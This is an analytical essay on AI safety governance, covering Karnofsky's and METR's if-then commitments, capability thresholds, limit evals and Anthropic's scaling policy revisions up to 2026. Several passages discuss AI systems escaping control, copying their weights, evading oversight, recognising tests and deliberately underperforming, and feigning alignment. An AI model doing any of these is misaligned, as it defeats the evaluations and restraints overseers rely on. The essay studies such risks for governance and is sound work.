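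By 2022 restraint was one safeguard among several, and the new one was training for good behaviour. Karnofsky had already combined a limit on the AI's actions with human review, gradual trials and unspecified security measures against reckless developers in 2012. But the limits now had to hold against AIs that, unlike his tool, might have acquired aims of their own.

Karnofsky's plan accepts some of the struggle between programmers and their AI that Yudkowsky had called the Adversarial Swamp. The plan could still be worthwhile if the restraints hold long enough to get useful safety research from AIs that nobody fully trusts. Suppose training produces bad goals 30% of the time, and the restraints then fail 20% of the time. The chance of both failures is 6%. But the 20% has to be the failure rate against an AI that is trying to get around the restraints, and Magma could run well-behaved AIs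 for years without learning that rate.

The plan also leaves Magma to judge whether its own test results are bad enough to stop, while a competitor may be only months behind. Karnofsky addressed that decision in 2023 by arguing for responsible scaling policies, under which a company would commit itself in advance.

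## The if-then commitments proposal, 2023 to 2024

In a responsible scaling policy (RSP), a company states in advance which abilities it could not handle safely and what it will do if a model turns out to have them. *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*, a talk on the website of the research organization FAR.AI, traces the idea to early 2023 and to METR (then ARC Evals), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Paul Christiano was among its advisers.

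Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* dates the company's policy to 19 September 2023. When Anthropic announced the policy, it credited ARC Evals with originating the framework. A week later, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) described the general form of such policies. METR credited Christiano with much of the content and design, and thanked Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing and language. Karnofsky was therefore one of several people behind the idea, and perhaps more its advocate than its designer.

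### What METR asked of a company

METR wanted a policy to answer five questions:

- Which observations would show that a model is, or strongly might be, too dangerous to develop further?
- Which of the company's current safeguards does it need in order to contain a catastrophe?
- How will it catch early warning signs promptly?
- If a model passes the limits and the safeguards can't quickly catch up, is the company prepared to pause?
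- How can outsiders check that it is keeping its word, and that it doesn't change the policy in a rushed or opaque way?

In METR's bioweapons example, a language model could walk a would-be terrorist through the biology. Its developer would then have to make sure that no user could get this help and that no one could steal the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that are needed to run the model. If the developer couldn't prevent misuse, it would have to keep the model from all users, including its own staff. If it couldn't prevent theft, it would have to secure the weights as well as possible and develop no more models with such abilities until its security improved.

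METR's other example was an AI that can acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. Criminals or hostile states could use it as an unusually flexible computer worm, and with even a few human helpers it might be impractical to shut down. The developer of such an AI needs security strong enough to keep the weights from outsiders and potentially from the model itself. So METR's version already covered both malicious people and an AI that escapes. METR thought the safeguards needed for some abilities, such as the potential to cause human extinction, were so far out of reach that a policy might commit the company to an indefinite pause.

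METR didn't expect voluntary policies to be enough. It edited its page on 26 October 2023 because readers worried that it would seem to present responsible scaling policies as a good substitute for regulation, or for an immediate pause that the whole world could reliably keep.

### A compromise from someone who wanted a pause

Asked whether he was for or against pausing AI development, Karnofsky (2023) answered in *We're Not Ready*, an October essay, that the world would pause now if it were all up to him. He put the risk of a world run by misaligned AI, or something much like it, at between 10% and 90% if developers built sufficiently advanced AI fairly soon and in roughly the current way. He saw more than a 10% chance of transformative AI within a few years. He thought the world could not be ready by then, because good security takes years to build and nobody can predict when alignment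 breakthroughs will come.

His ideal pause was global and backed by regulation. It would stop general improvements in AI beyond the best existing systems, production of more hardware for large training runs, and development of new algorithms that would contribute significantly to those improvements. The pause would end when researchers knew how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and resume before anyone went beyond that point. He thought it might be right to alternate between pauses and small advances for decades.

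He had not held this view a few years earlier. By 2023, researchers could learn a great deal by studying existing models, so much of his old complaint about designing safety measures for machines nobody had seen no longer applied. He also found it hard to rule out that a modestly larger model, or a better way of using an existing one, would be catastrophically dangerous.

He was much less sure about a partial pause. A ban on large training runs might still let people improve algorithms and build more chips, so progress could be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended. He thought a moratorium passed by the US Congress would probably be good, even with weak enforcement at first and no agreement abroad, but that a pause by executive order would be bad if the next president was likely to cancel it. He had little confidence in either judgment.

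Responsible scaling policies (RSPs) appealed to Karnofsky as a compromise. Some people thought the risks were farfetched. Others thought they were real but expected companies to solve the problems in time, partly by studying more advanced models. Still others cared more about keeping the United States ahead. He didn't expect these people to support an immediate pause, but he thought they could all agree that certain discoveries would justify one, and he hoped such agreement would make good regulation easier to pass.

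Some readers thought Karnofsky had given up too early. One pointed to surveys that seemed to show public support for a strongly enforced global pause. Another commenter doubted that this support would extend to a halt in chip production, which might effectively dismantle companies such as Nvidia. Neither could show what a legislature would do. If the first reader was right, Karnofsky may have been compromising with people whose support he didn't need.

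In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023), the AI pioneers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton and 23 colleagues called on major companies to make "if-then" commitments, the phrase that gave the 2024 proposal its name. Companies would commit to specific safety measures if they found specific "red-line" abilities in their systems. *Science* published the final version of the paper in May 2024. The researchers saw the commitments as a stopgap until regulation was ready. They wanted laws with the same structure, so that strict requirements would take effect automatically if AI advanced quickly and relax if it didn't. They also wanted governments to be prepared to license or halt the development of exceptionally capable systems.

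### From the threshold to the safeguard

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024), published by the Carnegie Endowment on 13 September, explained the idea to readers who had not followed this debate. A commitment needs a capability threshold, safeguards, tests of whether a model is near the threshold, and a developer willing to delay if the safeguards aren't ready.

He worked through one example, an AI that could replace a human expert as an adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the necessary expertise, and fewer still would want to use it this way. But an expert might be able to guide a novice remotely through messages, pictures and video. If an AI could do the same, everyone with access to it would in effect have an expert adviser.

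Karnofsky defines the threshold fairly exactly in his notes. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. The model crosses the threshold if its advice gives this person a substantial chance, for instance more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. At 10% per attempt, if ten such people tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Karnofsky left the meaning of "catastrophically damaging" open, but gave Covid-19, with its estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a point of reference.

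Once a model crosses the threshold, the developer may release it only in ways that would make even a determined person reliably fail to get such advice, and may store it only where a terrorist would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it. In practice, it would probably have to pause development at the first warning signs, since it would otherwise be paying to train a model it had promised not to store.

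Neither duty was easy to meet in 2024. Companies trained their models to refuse dangerous requests, but users could still "jailbreak" them, or get around the refusals with certain patterns of dialogue. A model that refused nearly everything would be safe but useless. Developers could try to remove the dangerous knowledge from the training data, but they might not find all of it, and might make the model worse at ordinary biology. Anyone with the weights could also undo the refusal training.

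Karnofsky suggested checking the first safeguard with a "red team", a group of people who try to get the dangerous advice out of the model and approve the safeguard only if they can't. For security, he pointed to guidelines from the research institute RAND on what it takes to protect model weights from different kinds of attackers. Security is harder to certify, because it depends on many separate practices and a weakness in one can make the others useless.

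The example also applies to companies that publish their weights. If anyone can remove a published model's refusals, publishing a model that has crossed the threshold breaks the commitment. Karnofsky left open whether every threshold should rule out publication. Open models help independent researchers, among others, and he thought some risks might justify guarding a company's private model but not giving up the benefits of a public one.

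He conceded that the danger depends on more than AI. Experts disagree about how easy biological weapons are to make, and strict controls on ordering synthetic DNA might stop a novice who had excellent advice. The threshold is therefore a judgment about a model under particular conditions, and people might reasonably move it if those controls improved.

### Testing for the threshold

The best test would be to give novices the model, basic equipment and ordinary sources such as textbooks, and tell them to make and release the weapon. Their results would be compared with those of a control group that had everything except the model. Nobody can run that experiment, so Karnofsky suggested substituting a harmless task of similar difficulty, such as work with a pathogen that can't spread between humans.

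Even this would be slow and expensive. If novices with the model succeeded 10% of the time, the chance that 30 of them would all fail is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%, so 30 failures would be good evidence that the true rate was lower. Ten failures would be weak evidence, because ten novices would all fail about 35% of the time. Giving 30 people the $50,000 each in Karnofsky's example would cost $1.5 million, not counting the control group or anyone's wages. They would also each have six months, and the company might have a better model by the time the results came in.

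Researchers could also have a human expert play a future AI, advising novices over a chat program. This would show where advice helps most, though it wouldn't measure any real model, and the transcripts could supply questions for quick automatic tests. It might also show that remote advice doesn't help novices much, which would make the threat less credible.

Most tests in 2024 were much easier than the threshold. A typical one asked the model questions about biology or chemistry. The reasoning behind an easy test is a chain:

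has the dangerous ability → can pass a realistic trial → can pass an easy test.

If any model with the dangerous ability would also pass an easier test, then a model that fails the test lacks the ability. But passing is only weak evidence of the ability, because many systems can answer biology questions but can't guide a novice through months of laboratory work. So as models improve and start passing the easy tests, the results stop being reassuring well before they become a clear sign of danger.

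In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, published on 10 December 2024, Karnofsky proposed "limit evals" for this situation. These are the hardest relevant tests that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. A model that passed them might still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test would be left to show it. Karnofsky argued that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model had crossed the threshold, and favour safeguards while doubt remained.

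### Whether people can agree without agreeing on dates

Karnofsky thought if-then commitments could appeal both to people who expected the dangerous ability soon and to people who expected it late or never. The first group would expect important safeguards before long, and the second would expect to pay for little more than tests. A simple calculation shows when this works. Let *P* be the probability that the ability arrives, *B* the harm that the safeguards would then prevent, *C* their cost and *T* the cost of testing. The commitment is worth

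*P* × (*B* − *C*) − *T*.

Suppose that *B* is 100, *C* is 20 and *T* is 1, in any unit. Someone who puts *P* at 50% values the commitment at 39, and someone who puts it at 5% values it at 3, so both should want it even though they disagree about how important it is.

This assumes that the company can wait to pay for the safeguards. Karnofsky's reason for planning ahead was that some safeguards take years. If the company has to spend half of *C* in advance, whether or not the ability ever arrives, the values change:

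| When the company pays for safeguards | Someone who puts *P* at 50% | Someone who puts *P* at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| All of it once the ability is near | 39 | 3 |
| Half in advance, half once the ability is near | 34 | −6.5 |

The skeptic now has a reason to object. The numbers are invented, but a real company would face the same problem if it followed Karnofsky's advice and planned its safeguards around when it expects to reach the threshold, because people disagree about when that will be. Agreement on the principle is still worth having, but it doesn't settle how much a company should spend this year on protecting a model it may not have for five years.

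The two sides also have to agree that *B* is larger than *C*. Karnofsky wrote that whether a commitment is wise depends on the specific risk. For the rest of the discussion he assumed, without trying to prove it, that some version of the commitment in his example did more good than harm.

### Who makes the promise, and who enforces it

By September 2024, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks, and sixteen companies had said they would have one by a summit in France in 2025. OpenAI rated models from "low" to "critical" in four categories of risk. It would release a model only if its rating with safeguards was "medium" or lower, and continue developing one only if that rating was "high" or lower. Google DeepMind listed thresholds and safeguards but would decide case by case which safeguards each threshold required. This made its commitment much less useful,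 because an outsider who knew that a model had crossed a threshold still couldn't tell which safeguards the company had to apply.

Karnofsky saw these frameworks as a trial run for regulation. In his example timeline, more companies, governments and civil society groups would publish commitments over the next one to two years, while those that already had them learned what was practical. Formal industry standards and outside audits would come next. After perhaps two years, policymakers could start to write regulations based on what had worked. In 2024 he thought it was probably too early for a law to prescribe specific commitments. But in the long run he wanted regulators to be stricter with AI developers than the developers would be with themselves, and he thought international coordination would probably be necessary too.

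Until then, enforcement depended mostly on the companies. Some of their policies provided for reports to the board, and some for outside audits. Karnofsky wrote that nobody should expect voluntary commitments to keep companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. He also expected any given ability to become cheaper to produce, which would bring in developers who had made no such commitments.

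If a careful company slows down, a careless one might therefore overtake it. Karnofsky suggested that early commitments could have "escape clauses", which would free a company from its commitments if somebody who wasn't following the same rules was close to building more capable models. Under METR's stricter version, the company must first have exhausted its other ways of reducing the danger, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It must then tell its staff, its board and the government that its own work is no longer safe, and support immediate limits on every developer, including itself.

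Under the short clause, a single uncommitted rival could release every company that had made a promise, and the public might hear nothing about it. METR's clause would require a company to make an embarrassing admission that could push a government to act. But neither clause obliges a company to stop, so in a close race, when stopping matters most, a voluntary commitment with either one can at best give the government a warning.

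*Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on the website of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposes a different response to the race. When one developer's model fails a set of safety tests, the other developers are told and pause related work too. They resume only after someone has analyzed the dangerous ability and taken adequate precautions. The careful company keeps its place in the race if its rivals take part, but in the weakest version of the scheme, only public pressure keeps them participating.

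Karnofsky disclosed in the September paper, and again in two Carnegie pieces that December, that he was married to the president of Anthropic and had financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He had disclosed the same interests in *We're Not Ready*, where a reader asked whether they explained why he favoured RSPs over an immediate pause. The question is fair, since RSPs let both companies keep growing until a test result requires them to stop. But he also said publicly that he would choose a pause, which would presumably have cost his family a great deal of money. The conflict of interest is most worrying where readers can't check his argument, as with his judgment of how much political support a pause could get.

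### Six candidate thresholds

Companies had published their thresholds without saying how they chose them. In the December paper, Karnofsky proposed criteria that a good threshold should meet:

- A plausible account connects the ability to a danger that society doesn't already face.
- The safeguards may be hard to build. If a cheap and quick measure would do, developers should simply take it as soon as the risk seems at all plausible.
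- Without the safeguards, the potential damage is very high. He looked for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion.
- The description is clear enough to guide the design of a limit eval.
- The ability might emerge fairly soon.

The damage has to remain high after society has had time to respond, which rules out many familiar worries. An AI that is very good at fraud might cause trouble at first, but banks would invest in better detection, perhaps using the same AI. A pandemic gives people much less time to adapt.

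Karnofsky ended up with six candidates. The table below separates misuse by people from "rogue AI", meaning an AI that pursues its own goals against its developers' wishes.

| Capability | Source of the danger |
|---|---|
| Advising a nonexpert well enough to produce and release a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon | Misuse by individuals or small groups |
| Helping several moderately resourced state programs develop such weapons as well as a top team could in 2023 | Misuse by states |
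| Raising a moderately resourced state's remote hacking to the level of the best intelligence services | Misuse by states |
| Dramatically speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws | Misuse by hackers, including states |
| Dramatically increasing how many people professional persuaders can sway per dollar | Mainly misuse, with rogue AI as a further concern |
| Automating AI research, or dramatically accelerating it | Both rogue AI and misuse |

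Security that stops a terrorist may not stop a foreign intelligence service, so developers need stronger safeguards for the state-level thresholds. Karnofsky thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker for the two hacking thresholds than for some of the others, partly because the same abilities would help defenders find and fix flaws. For persuasion, he considered that it may sometimes be best to let everyone use the model, because if companies forbid political uses, only people willing to break the rules or steal the model will have the advantage.

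His limit evals were more concrete than most proposals of the time. To test persuasion, experts would try to use AI to change people's votes at a much lower cost than television advertising or canvassing, and they would measure the results with a randomized experiment. For the state weapons threshold, he cited the Nth Country Experiment, in which an American nuclear laboratory challenged physicists who had just finished their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information.

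The last threshold has the widest consequences. Karnofsky guessed that a top company's frontier research teams had at most a few hundred people each. An AI that could replace them might amount to adding hundreds of thousands more, because the company could run many copies. Progress could then accelerate until a lead of a few months gave one company or country vastly better AI than anyone else. Methods would also change quickly, which would make a model more likely to develop dangerous goals before anybody understood how it worked.

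For this threshold Karnofsky wanted security against the strongest espionage programs, a framework for international coordination, and a plan for preventing and detecting rogue behaviour that a wide range of alignment researchers would support. The security requirement is hard to meet but fairly easy to state, whereas in 2024 nobody could say what a sufficient plan against rogue AI would contain. A company could therefore promise to have such a plan without knowing what the promise required, and a regulator would struggle to judge whether the company had kept it.

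Most of the list concerns misuse. Karnofsky mentioned possible thresholds for planning, coordination and evading human oversight but did not include them among the six. This may be partly because his criteria favour abilities with a clear test, and it is easier to count votes or software flaws than to measure whether an AI could escape supervision. He called the list a sketch and wrote that none of the supporting analyses of potential damage had yet become an in-depth public report.

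### The case for publishing early and revising

Scholars could reasonably complain that all this was too vague to protect anybody. Six days later, Karnofsky (2024) defended the vagueness in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency as AI Products*. He thought companies should develop their safety policies the way software companies often develop a "minimum viable product", releasing a first version just good enough to try and improving it as they learn.

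He contrasted AI with industries that have mature methods for assessing risk. The US nuclear regulator estimates the probability of a limited set of accidents, those that could damage a reactor's core. The Food and Drug Administration asks for studies of a drug's effects on health indicators chosen in advance. Someone assessing the danger of a future AI has no such AI to study and no past incidents to count. Solid methods could take decades to develop, and the dangerous systems may already exist by the time there is good evidence.

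Karnofsky therefore rejected delaying either AI or all regulation until AI's risks are well understood. He called these options less appealing and less realistic given how long the wait could be. He had written a year earlier that he would choose a pause of perhaps decades if it were up to him, so "less realistic" was probably the more important reason. He advised critics to worry less about whether the first policies were rigorous and more about whether companies kept revising them and resolved the questions left open. He was not satisfied by that standard either, because few companies had published revisions by December 2024.

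The comparison with products is imperfect because a company soon hears from users about a bad product, but gets much less feedback on whether a safety policy would prevent a rare catastrophe. It learns quickly about the policy's drawbacks, such as a delayed launch or security rules that irritate the staff, so revisions based on experience may tend to make the policy more convenient. Karnofsky noted that Anthropic had already revised its policy for more flexibility after trying to implement it. Outsiders would struggle to tell whether such a change was sensible learning or part of a gradual retreat. Red teams help by finding flaws in safeguards before criminals do, but they don't test the company's willingness to stop.

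Governments can't revise laws as easily as companies revise policies, since every change means another political fight. Karnofsky suggested some ways around this. A law could require companies to publish safety practices and submit to audits while leaving the details to them. A government could set up an expert institute with limited powers, and later expand or reduce those powers depending on how well it did. Or legislators could give general guidance on lawsuits over actual or imminent harm and leave the particulars to the courts.

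### Thresholds noticed too late

A developer might not discover that a model is dangerous until after training it. Developers usually guard against this with a buffer, acting when tests suggest that the threshold is near. Anthropic's first policy, for instance, called for tests at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also counts better methods, and aimed for a sixfold buffer. A model that narrowly passed one test could then increase fourfold in effective compute before the next and still be below the real threshold.

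That works if abilities grow fairly smoothly with effective compute. It fails if an ability appears suddenly, or if somebody finds a way to get much more out of a finished model, such as giving it new tools. By then a thief may have the weights, or the company may have published them, and a later commitment can't undo that. Karnofsky conceded that the framework probably couldn't be cautious enough for some people who think the risks are huge and imminent, and he warned that if extremely dangerous abilities came within a few years, the commitments might not be developed enough to contain them. He was close to that group himself, and had written in 2023 that even slightly larger models added to the risk for this reason. He argued that the commitments are better than what companies would otherwise do, which is a much weaker claim than that they are safe.

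If-then commitments also suit some dangers better than others. A threshold can help prevent a single foreseeable catastrophe, but it does little about harm that builds up through many small incidents or about risks nobody has thought of. Strong security might happen to help with those unforeseen risks.

### Tests that miss an ability

Bengio and colleagues pointed out that tests can sometimes demonstrate a dangerous ability but can't reliably rule one out. A model that fails under one set of instructions may succeed under another, or after further training. Karnofsky agreed that complete certainty would probably never be possible. He wanted skilled researchers to have the time and resources to get the best performance they could from the model, so that a criminal would be unlikely to do better.

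This is a good answer if the model just needs better instructions or tools. It is less convincing if the model recognizes the test and deliberately does badly, because failing an easy test shows that the ability is absent only if the model was trying. Bengio and colleagues warned that advanced systems might behave differently during evaluation. So the tests are most trustworthy for thresholds about human misuse of a cooperative model, and least trustworthy for concerns about the AI's own goals.

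Some critics concluded that developers should have to prove their systems are safe. *Taking control* (2023), a report written for the UK's AI Safety Summit that November, called responsible scaling and other voluntary commitments insufficient and recommended that governments require affirmative evidence of safety. Bengio and colleagues also wanted the burden of proof to fall on developers, who would present "safety cases", structured arguments with evidence that a system will stay within acceptable limits.

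The choice between a simple threshold rule and the critics' rule makes little practical difference for a weak model, because failing an easy test is decent evidence of safety. The rules lead to different decisions when a model passes the easy tests and nobody has finished the hard ones. The company then continues under the threshold rule until somebody shows that the model is dangerous, but under the critics' rule it stops until it can show that the model is safe. METR's phrase "strongly might be" and Karnofsky's treatment of limit evals are both closer to the critics' position, but they leave the company to judge how strong the possibility of danger is.

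### Conditions that AI has already met

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a LessWrong post, asks which if-then commitments people would have made in 2020. It suggests they would have agreed to pause if an AI pretended to be aligned or showed what looked like deceptive or misaligned behaviour. AI models have since done such things, or come close. The post concludes that companies should pause at least until AI safety researchers agree on the right safeguards and companies have fully implemented them.

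Nobody made this promise in 2020, and it is easy to write a condition that is already known to have come true. The condition also fails some of Karnofsky's criteria. It describes a behaviour rather than a level of ability, and a weak model that deceives its testers in an experiment may be unable to do serious damage. A supporter of if-then commitments could therefore accept the observation without agreeing that it should trigger a pause.

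The objection is stronger as a criticism of the tests. If models sometimes pretend, their failures on dangerous tasks are weaker evidence that they lack the ability, even if the pretending is harmless. The post also addresses possible disputes over whether models really met the conditions, arguing that a developer should pause when a system looks potentially dangerous, without waiting for certainty.

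The practical worry behind the thought experiment is that people may find an ability alarming when it is hypothetical but ordinary once a product has it. Karnofsky wanted companies to revise their thresholds as they learned, so a company that raises a threshold just as its model approaches it can say it is following his advice. METR had asked companies not to make such changes in a rushed or opaque way, but under a voluntary policy the company that wants the change also approves it.

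## Anthropic's policy in use and its 2026 rewrite

Anthropic was the first AI company to publish a frontier safety framework, and eleven others have followed, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment on the blog of the Centre for the Governance of AI. Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026. It implemented one demanding set of safeguards because the policy called for them, and later withdrew its promise to stop if it couldn't implement the next set. Karnofsky, who had argued for such promises in his Carnegie papers, led the rewrite that removed that promise.

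### The promise of 2023

The first version sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models Anthropic then had, and ASL-3 covered more capable models, such as one that could help someone make a biological weapon. Anthropic described both levels in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined. Language models were then little more than chat programs, and Anthropic wrote in 2026 that it had hoped to define the later levels once it better understood what stronger models would be like.

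Anthropic used tests to decide when a model needed the next level of safeguards. It had to run them at every fourfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of improvements to a finished model. If it couldn't put the next level's safeguards in place in time, it would pause development and deployment. The ASL-3 safeguards mainly restrained users who wanted a weapon and thieves who wanted the model weights, while the pause clause restrained Anthropic itself.

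The first pause clause let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. A commercial rival that was merely less careful would hardly have qualified, so the clause was close to unconditional, though Anthropic could always rewrite the policy.

### What a year of testing changed

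In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported a few failures to follow its own rules. It had finished one round of tests three days late. In one area it had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer, because its methods couldn't predict a buffer with any confidence. Some tests also lacked basic ways of improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts.

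The missing attempts matter more than the three days. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent attempt, the chance that at least one of *N* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is about 64%. A tester who allows only one attempt would therefore underestimate how much the model could help a patient criminal who can tell which attempt worked. Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models, and judged that none of these failures had posed more than a minimal risk.

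Version 2.0, released with the review, was looser in several ways. Anthropic doubled the three-month interval to six months, partly because the shorter one had forced its teams to rush. It replaced the fixed buffer with a general duty to estimate how further progress would affect the results. A model's ability to copy itself and survive independently now triggered more tests instead of stronger safeguards. That threshold had concerned an AI acting on its own, and Anthropic now believed that the level of ability it had first considered didn't need ASL-3.

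It also widened the exception to the pause clause. Anthropic could now lower its safeguards if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. In that case, Anthropic would press the US government to act. The change was in a footnote, but it made the promise to pause depend on what competitors did.

In another respect, version 2.0 was stricter. Anthropic had earlier relied on tests specified in advance, but now it had to make an affirmative case that a model was still far enough from a threshold. This change, which had consequences within a year, moved part of the burden of proof onto the company, as critics of the simple threshold rule had wanted.

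### ASL-3 without a verdict

Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 without having established that the model had crossed the threshold for chemical and biological weapons. By then, its models passed most of the biology tests that it could run quickly and easily. Anthropic later explained that this put it in a "zone of ambiguity", where it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing such tests wasn't strong evidence that the risk was high either.

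Under the first policy this might have led to an argument over whether the model had reached the next level, but under version 2.0 it was enough that Anthropic could not show that the model was safely below it. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to gather more evidence, but the results were still ambiguous in February 2026, partly because better models had appeared by the time the trial ended.

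The main safeguards, most of which Anthropic still lists in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), restrain different parties:

| Safeguard | How it works | Whom it restrains |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Separate AI models read requests and answers, and block help with these weapons | Users |
| Access controls | Anthropic exempts only trusted users from the classifiers | Users |
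| Red teams, bug bounties and threat intelligence | People search for jailbreaks, and for signs that others have found them | Nobody directly, but they test the limits on users |
| Limits on outgoing data | The computers that hold the weights can send data out only slowly | Thieves, and in principle a model trying to copy itself |
| The release rule | A model that needs these safeguards can't go on sale without them | Anthropic |

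The limit on outgoing data relies on the weights being large. At one megabyte a second, a thief would need more than eleven days to take a terabyte, which gives the company time to notice. None of these measures was mainly meant to contain an AI with bad goals, so May 2025 was much more a test of restraints on people and on the developer than of the kind of restraint Yudkowsky had doubted.

That same month, Anthropic reduced the range of potential thieves that ASL-3 security had to stop. Version 2.2 of its policy, effective on 14 May, excluded all sophisticated insiders, where the policy had earlier excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called the change minor, and reasoned that a jailbreak that worked for everyone would give far more people access to a dangerous model than one dishonest engineer could. That reasoning is plausible for weapons made by amateurs.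 But the company relaxed the requirement just as it came due, and an outsider could not easily tell whether it did so because of better analysis or because of the deadline.

Karnofsky, who by then worked on the policy full time, thought the classifiers were the best evidence that it worked. Making them effective required researchers, engineers, sales staff and partner companies, many of whom had other priorities and their own ideas about what was dangerous. A published requirement gave them a common goal, and he believed Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something like it. He was less sure that the result was worth so much effort. He also thought the emphasis on guarding the weights might have drawn attention away from duller security work that would have protected the company against more kinds of attack.

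### The safeguards Anthropic could not afford

The rule that had worked in May 2025 would have very different effects at the next level. People at Anthropic generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protecting the weights against state-backed attackers. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that the company's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing the relevant thresholds within two years. He saw no way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models enough to have a similar effect. RAND had called its highest security standard, meant to stop the most capable attackers, "currently not possible".

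If Anthropic had to act whenever it couldn't rule out a dangerous ability, it might have to stop for years without being able to show that its models were dangerous. The company could lose its place among the leading developers by acting early with ASL-4, whereas acting early with ASL-3 had only cost some money and annoyed some customers.

It was already getting hard to rule out that Anthropic's models had crossed one threshold, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risks from a misaligned model. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but admitted that the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, version 3.0 of the policy dropped the threshold and the duty attached to it. By then Anthropic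 had begun to publish reports on the risk of sabotage by its strongest models, which partly overlapped with what the affirmative case would have covered.

### Recommendations and plans

Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic had previously described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. It removed this language, and divided the old map from thresholds to safeguards into what it would do by itself and what it thought every frontier developer should do. By July 2026 the division was as follows:

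| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training to make known types of chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become much more dangerous |
| Replacing the rare experts needed for new types of such weapons | Extend that protection to more uses, and advise governments on detection and response | The same argument for well-funded groups, with much stronger security |
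| AI with enough access and ability to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Report on the models' abilities, their behaviour and how Anthropic monitors them | A strong argument that they will not commit such sabotage |
| Automating research, or dramatically accelerating it | Research on security, full logs of AI development, tests of the models' alignment, better red teams and published reports | Strong arguments covering state-backed thieves, malicious staff and the AI's own goals |

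The two differ little on the first row, since Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard as well as its own. The gap is widest in the last row. The recommendation there is that even a company's chief executive should not be able to get around the company's rules on using the models. Anthropic's own plan is research, monitoring and reports. Anthropic expects to lead the industry in safe practice but does not guarantee the safety of AI that advanced.

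Anthropic justifies the split as a collective action problem. If one developer stops while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the careful one can no longer do safety research on the best models. Suppose five companies each create an independent 2% risk of catastrophe, for a total risk of 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If one company stops, the total falls to about 7.8%, but if its absence raises the risk from each of the others to 2.5%, the total returns to about 9.6%. The argument therefore depends on the careful company's exit making the others more dangerous. Anthropic gives reasons to expect this effect but doesn't estimate its size. It also acknowledges that the situation has not yet arisen.

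### What replaced the promise to stop

The new policy requires Anthropic to publish two kinds of document. One is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals meant to be ambitious but achievable. Anthropic does not treat them as hard commitments. It grades its own progress publicly and says it will try not to weaken goals just because it has failed to meet them.

One of Anthropic's early goals was to find jailbreaks by its own methods at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined, by 1 January 2027. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026 with an automated system, which it compared with bounties run between April and September. This is the sort of goal Karnofsky wanted, because a team can plan for it and finish it. However, it is much narrower than keeping state-backed attackers from misusing a model, and Anthropic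 itself judged whether it had been met.

The other document is a Risk Report, due every three to six months. It covers models on sale and models in internal use that pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones, and gives Anthropic's view of how large the risks are and whether the benefits justify them. The argument about misaligned models in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, consists of eight claims. Some concern the AI's goals, such as that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Others concern restraints, such as that monitoring would probably limit the harm if a model misbehaved. Anthropic also lists reasons it might be wrong, including that models may recognize tests more often than it believes.

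If the risk from the whole industry is high, Anthropic may still go ahead by arguing that its own models add little to it. It then has to compare itself with its competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public and seek regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the report must be approved by the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. Anthropic can still proceed under these rules, though it is harder to do so quietly.

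Anthropic must obtain an outside review if the Trust asks for one. It must also obtain one when a report on a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automated AI research, leaves out so much that readers can't judge its conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company and no close personal ties to its staff. They see an almost complete version of the report and may criticize it in public, but may not reveal confidential information.

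A promise to delay survives in an appendix on competitors, which describes two situations:

- Anthropic has built a highly capable model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that it has contained the risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument. It will then delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs.

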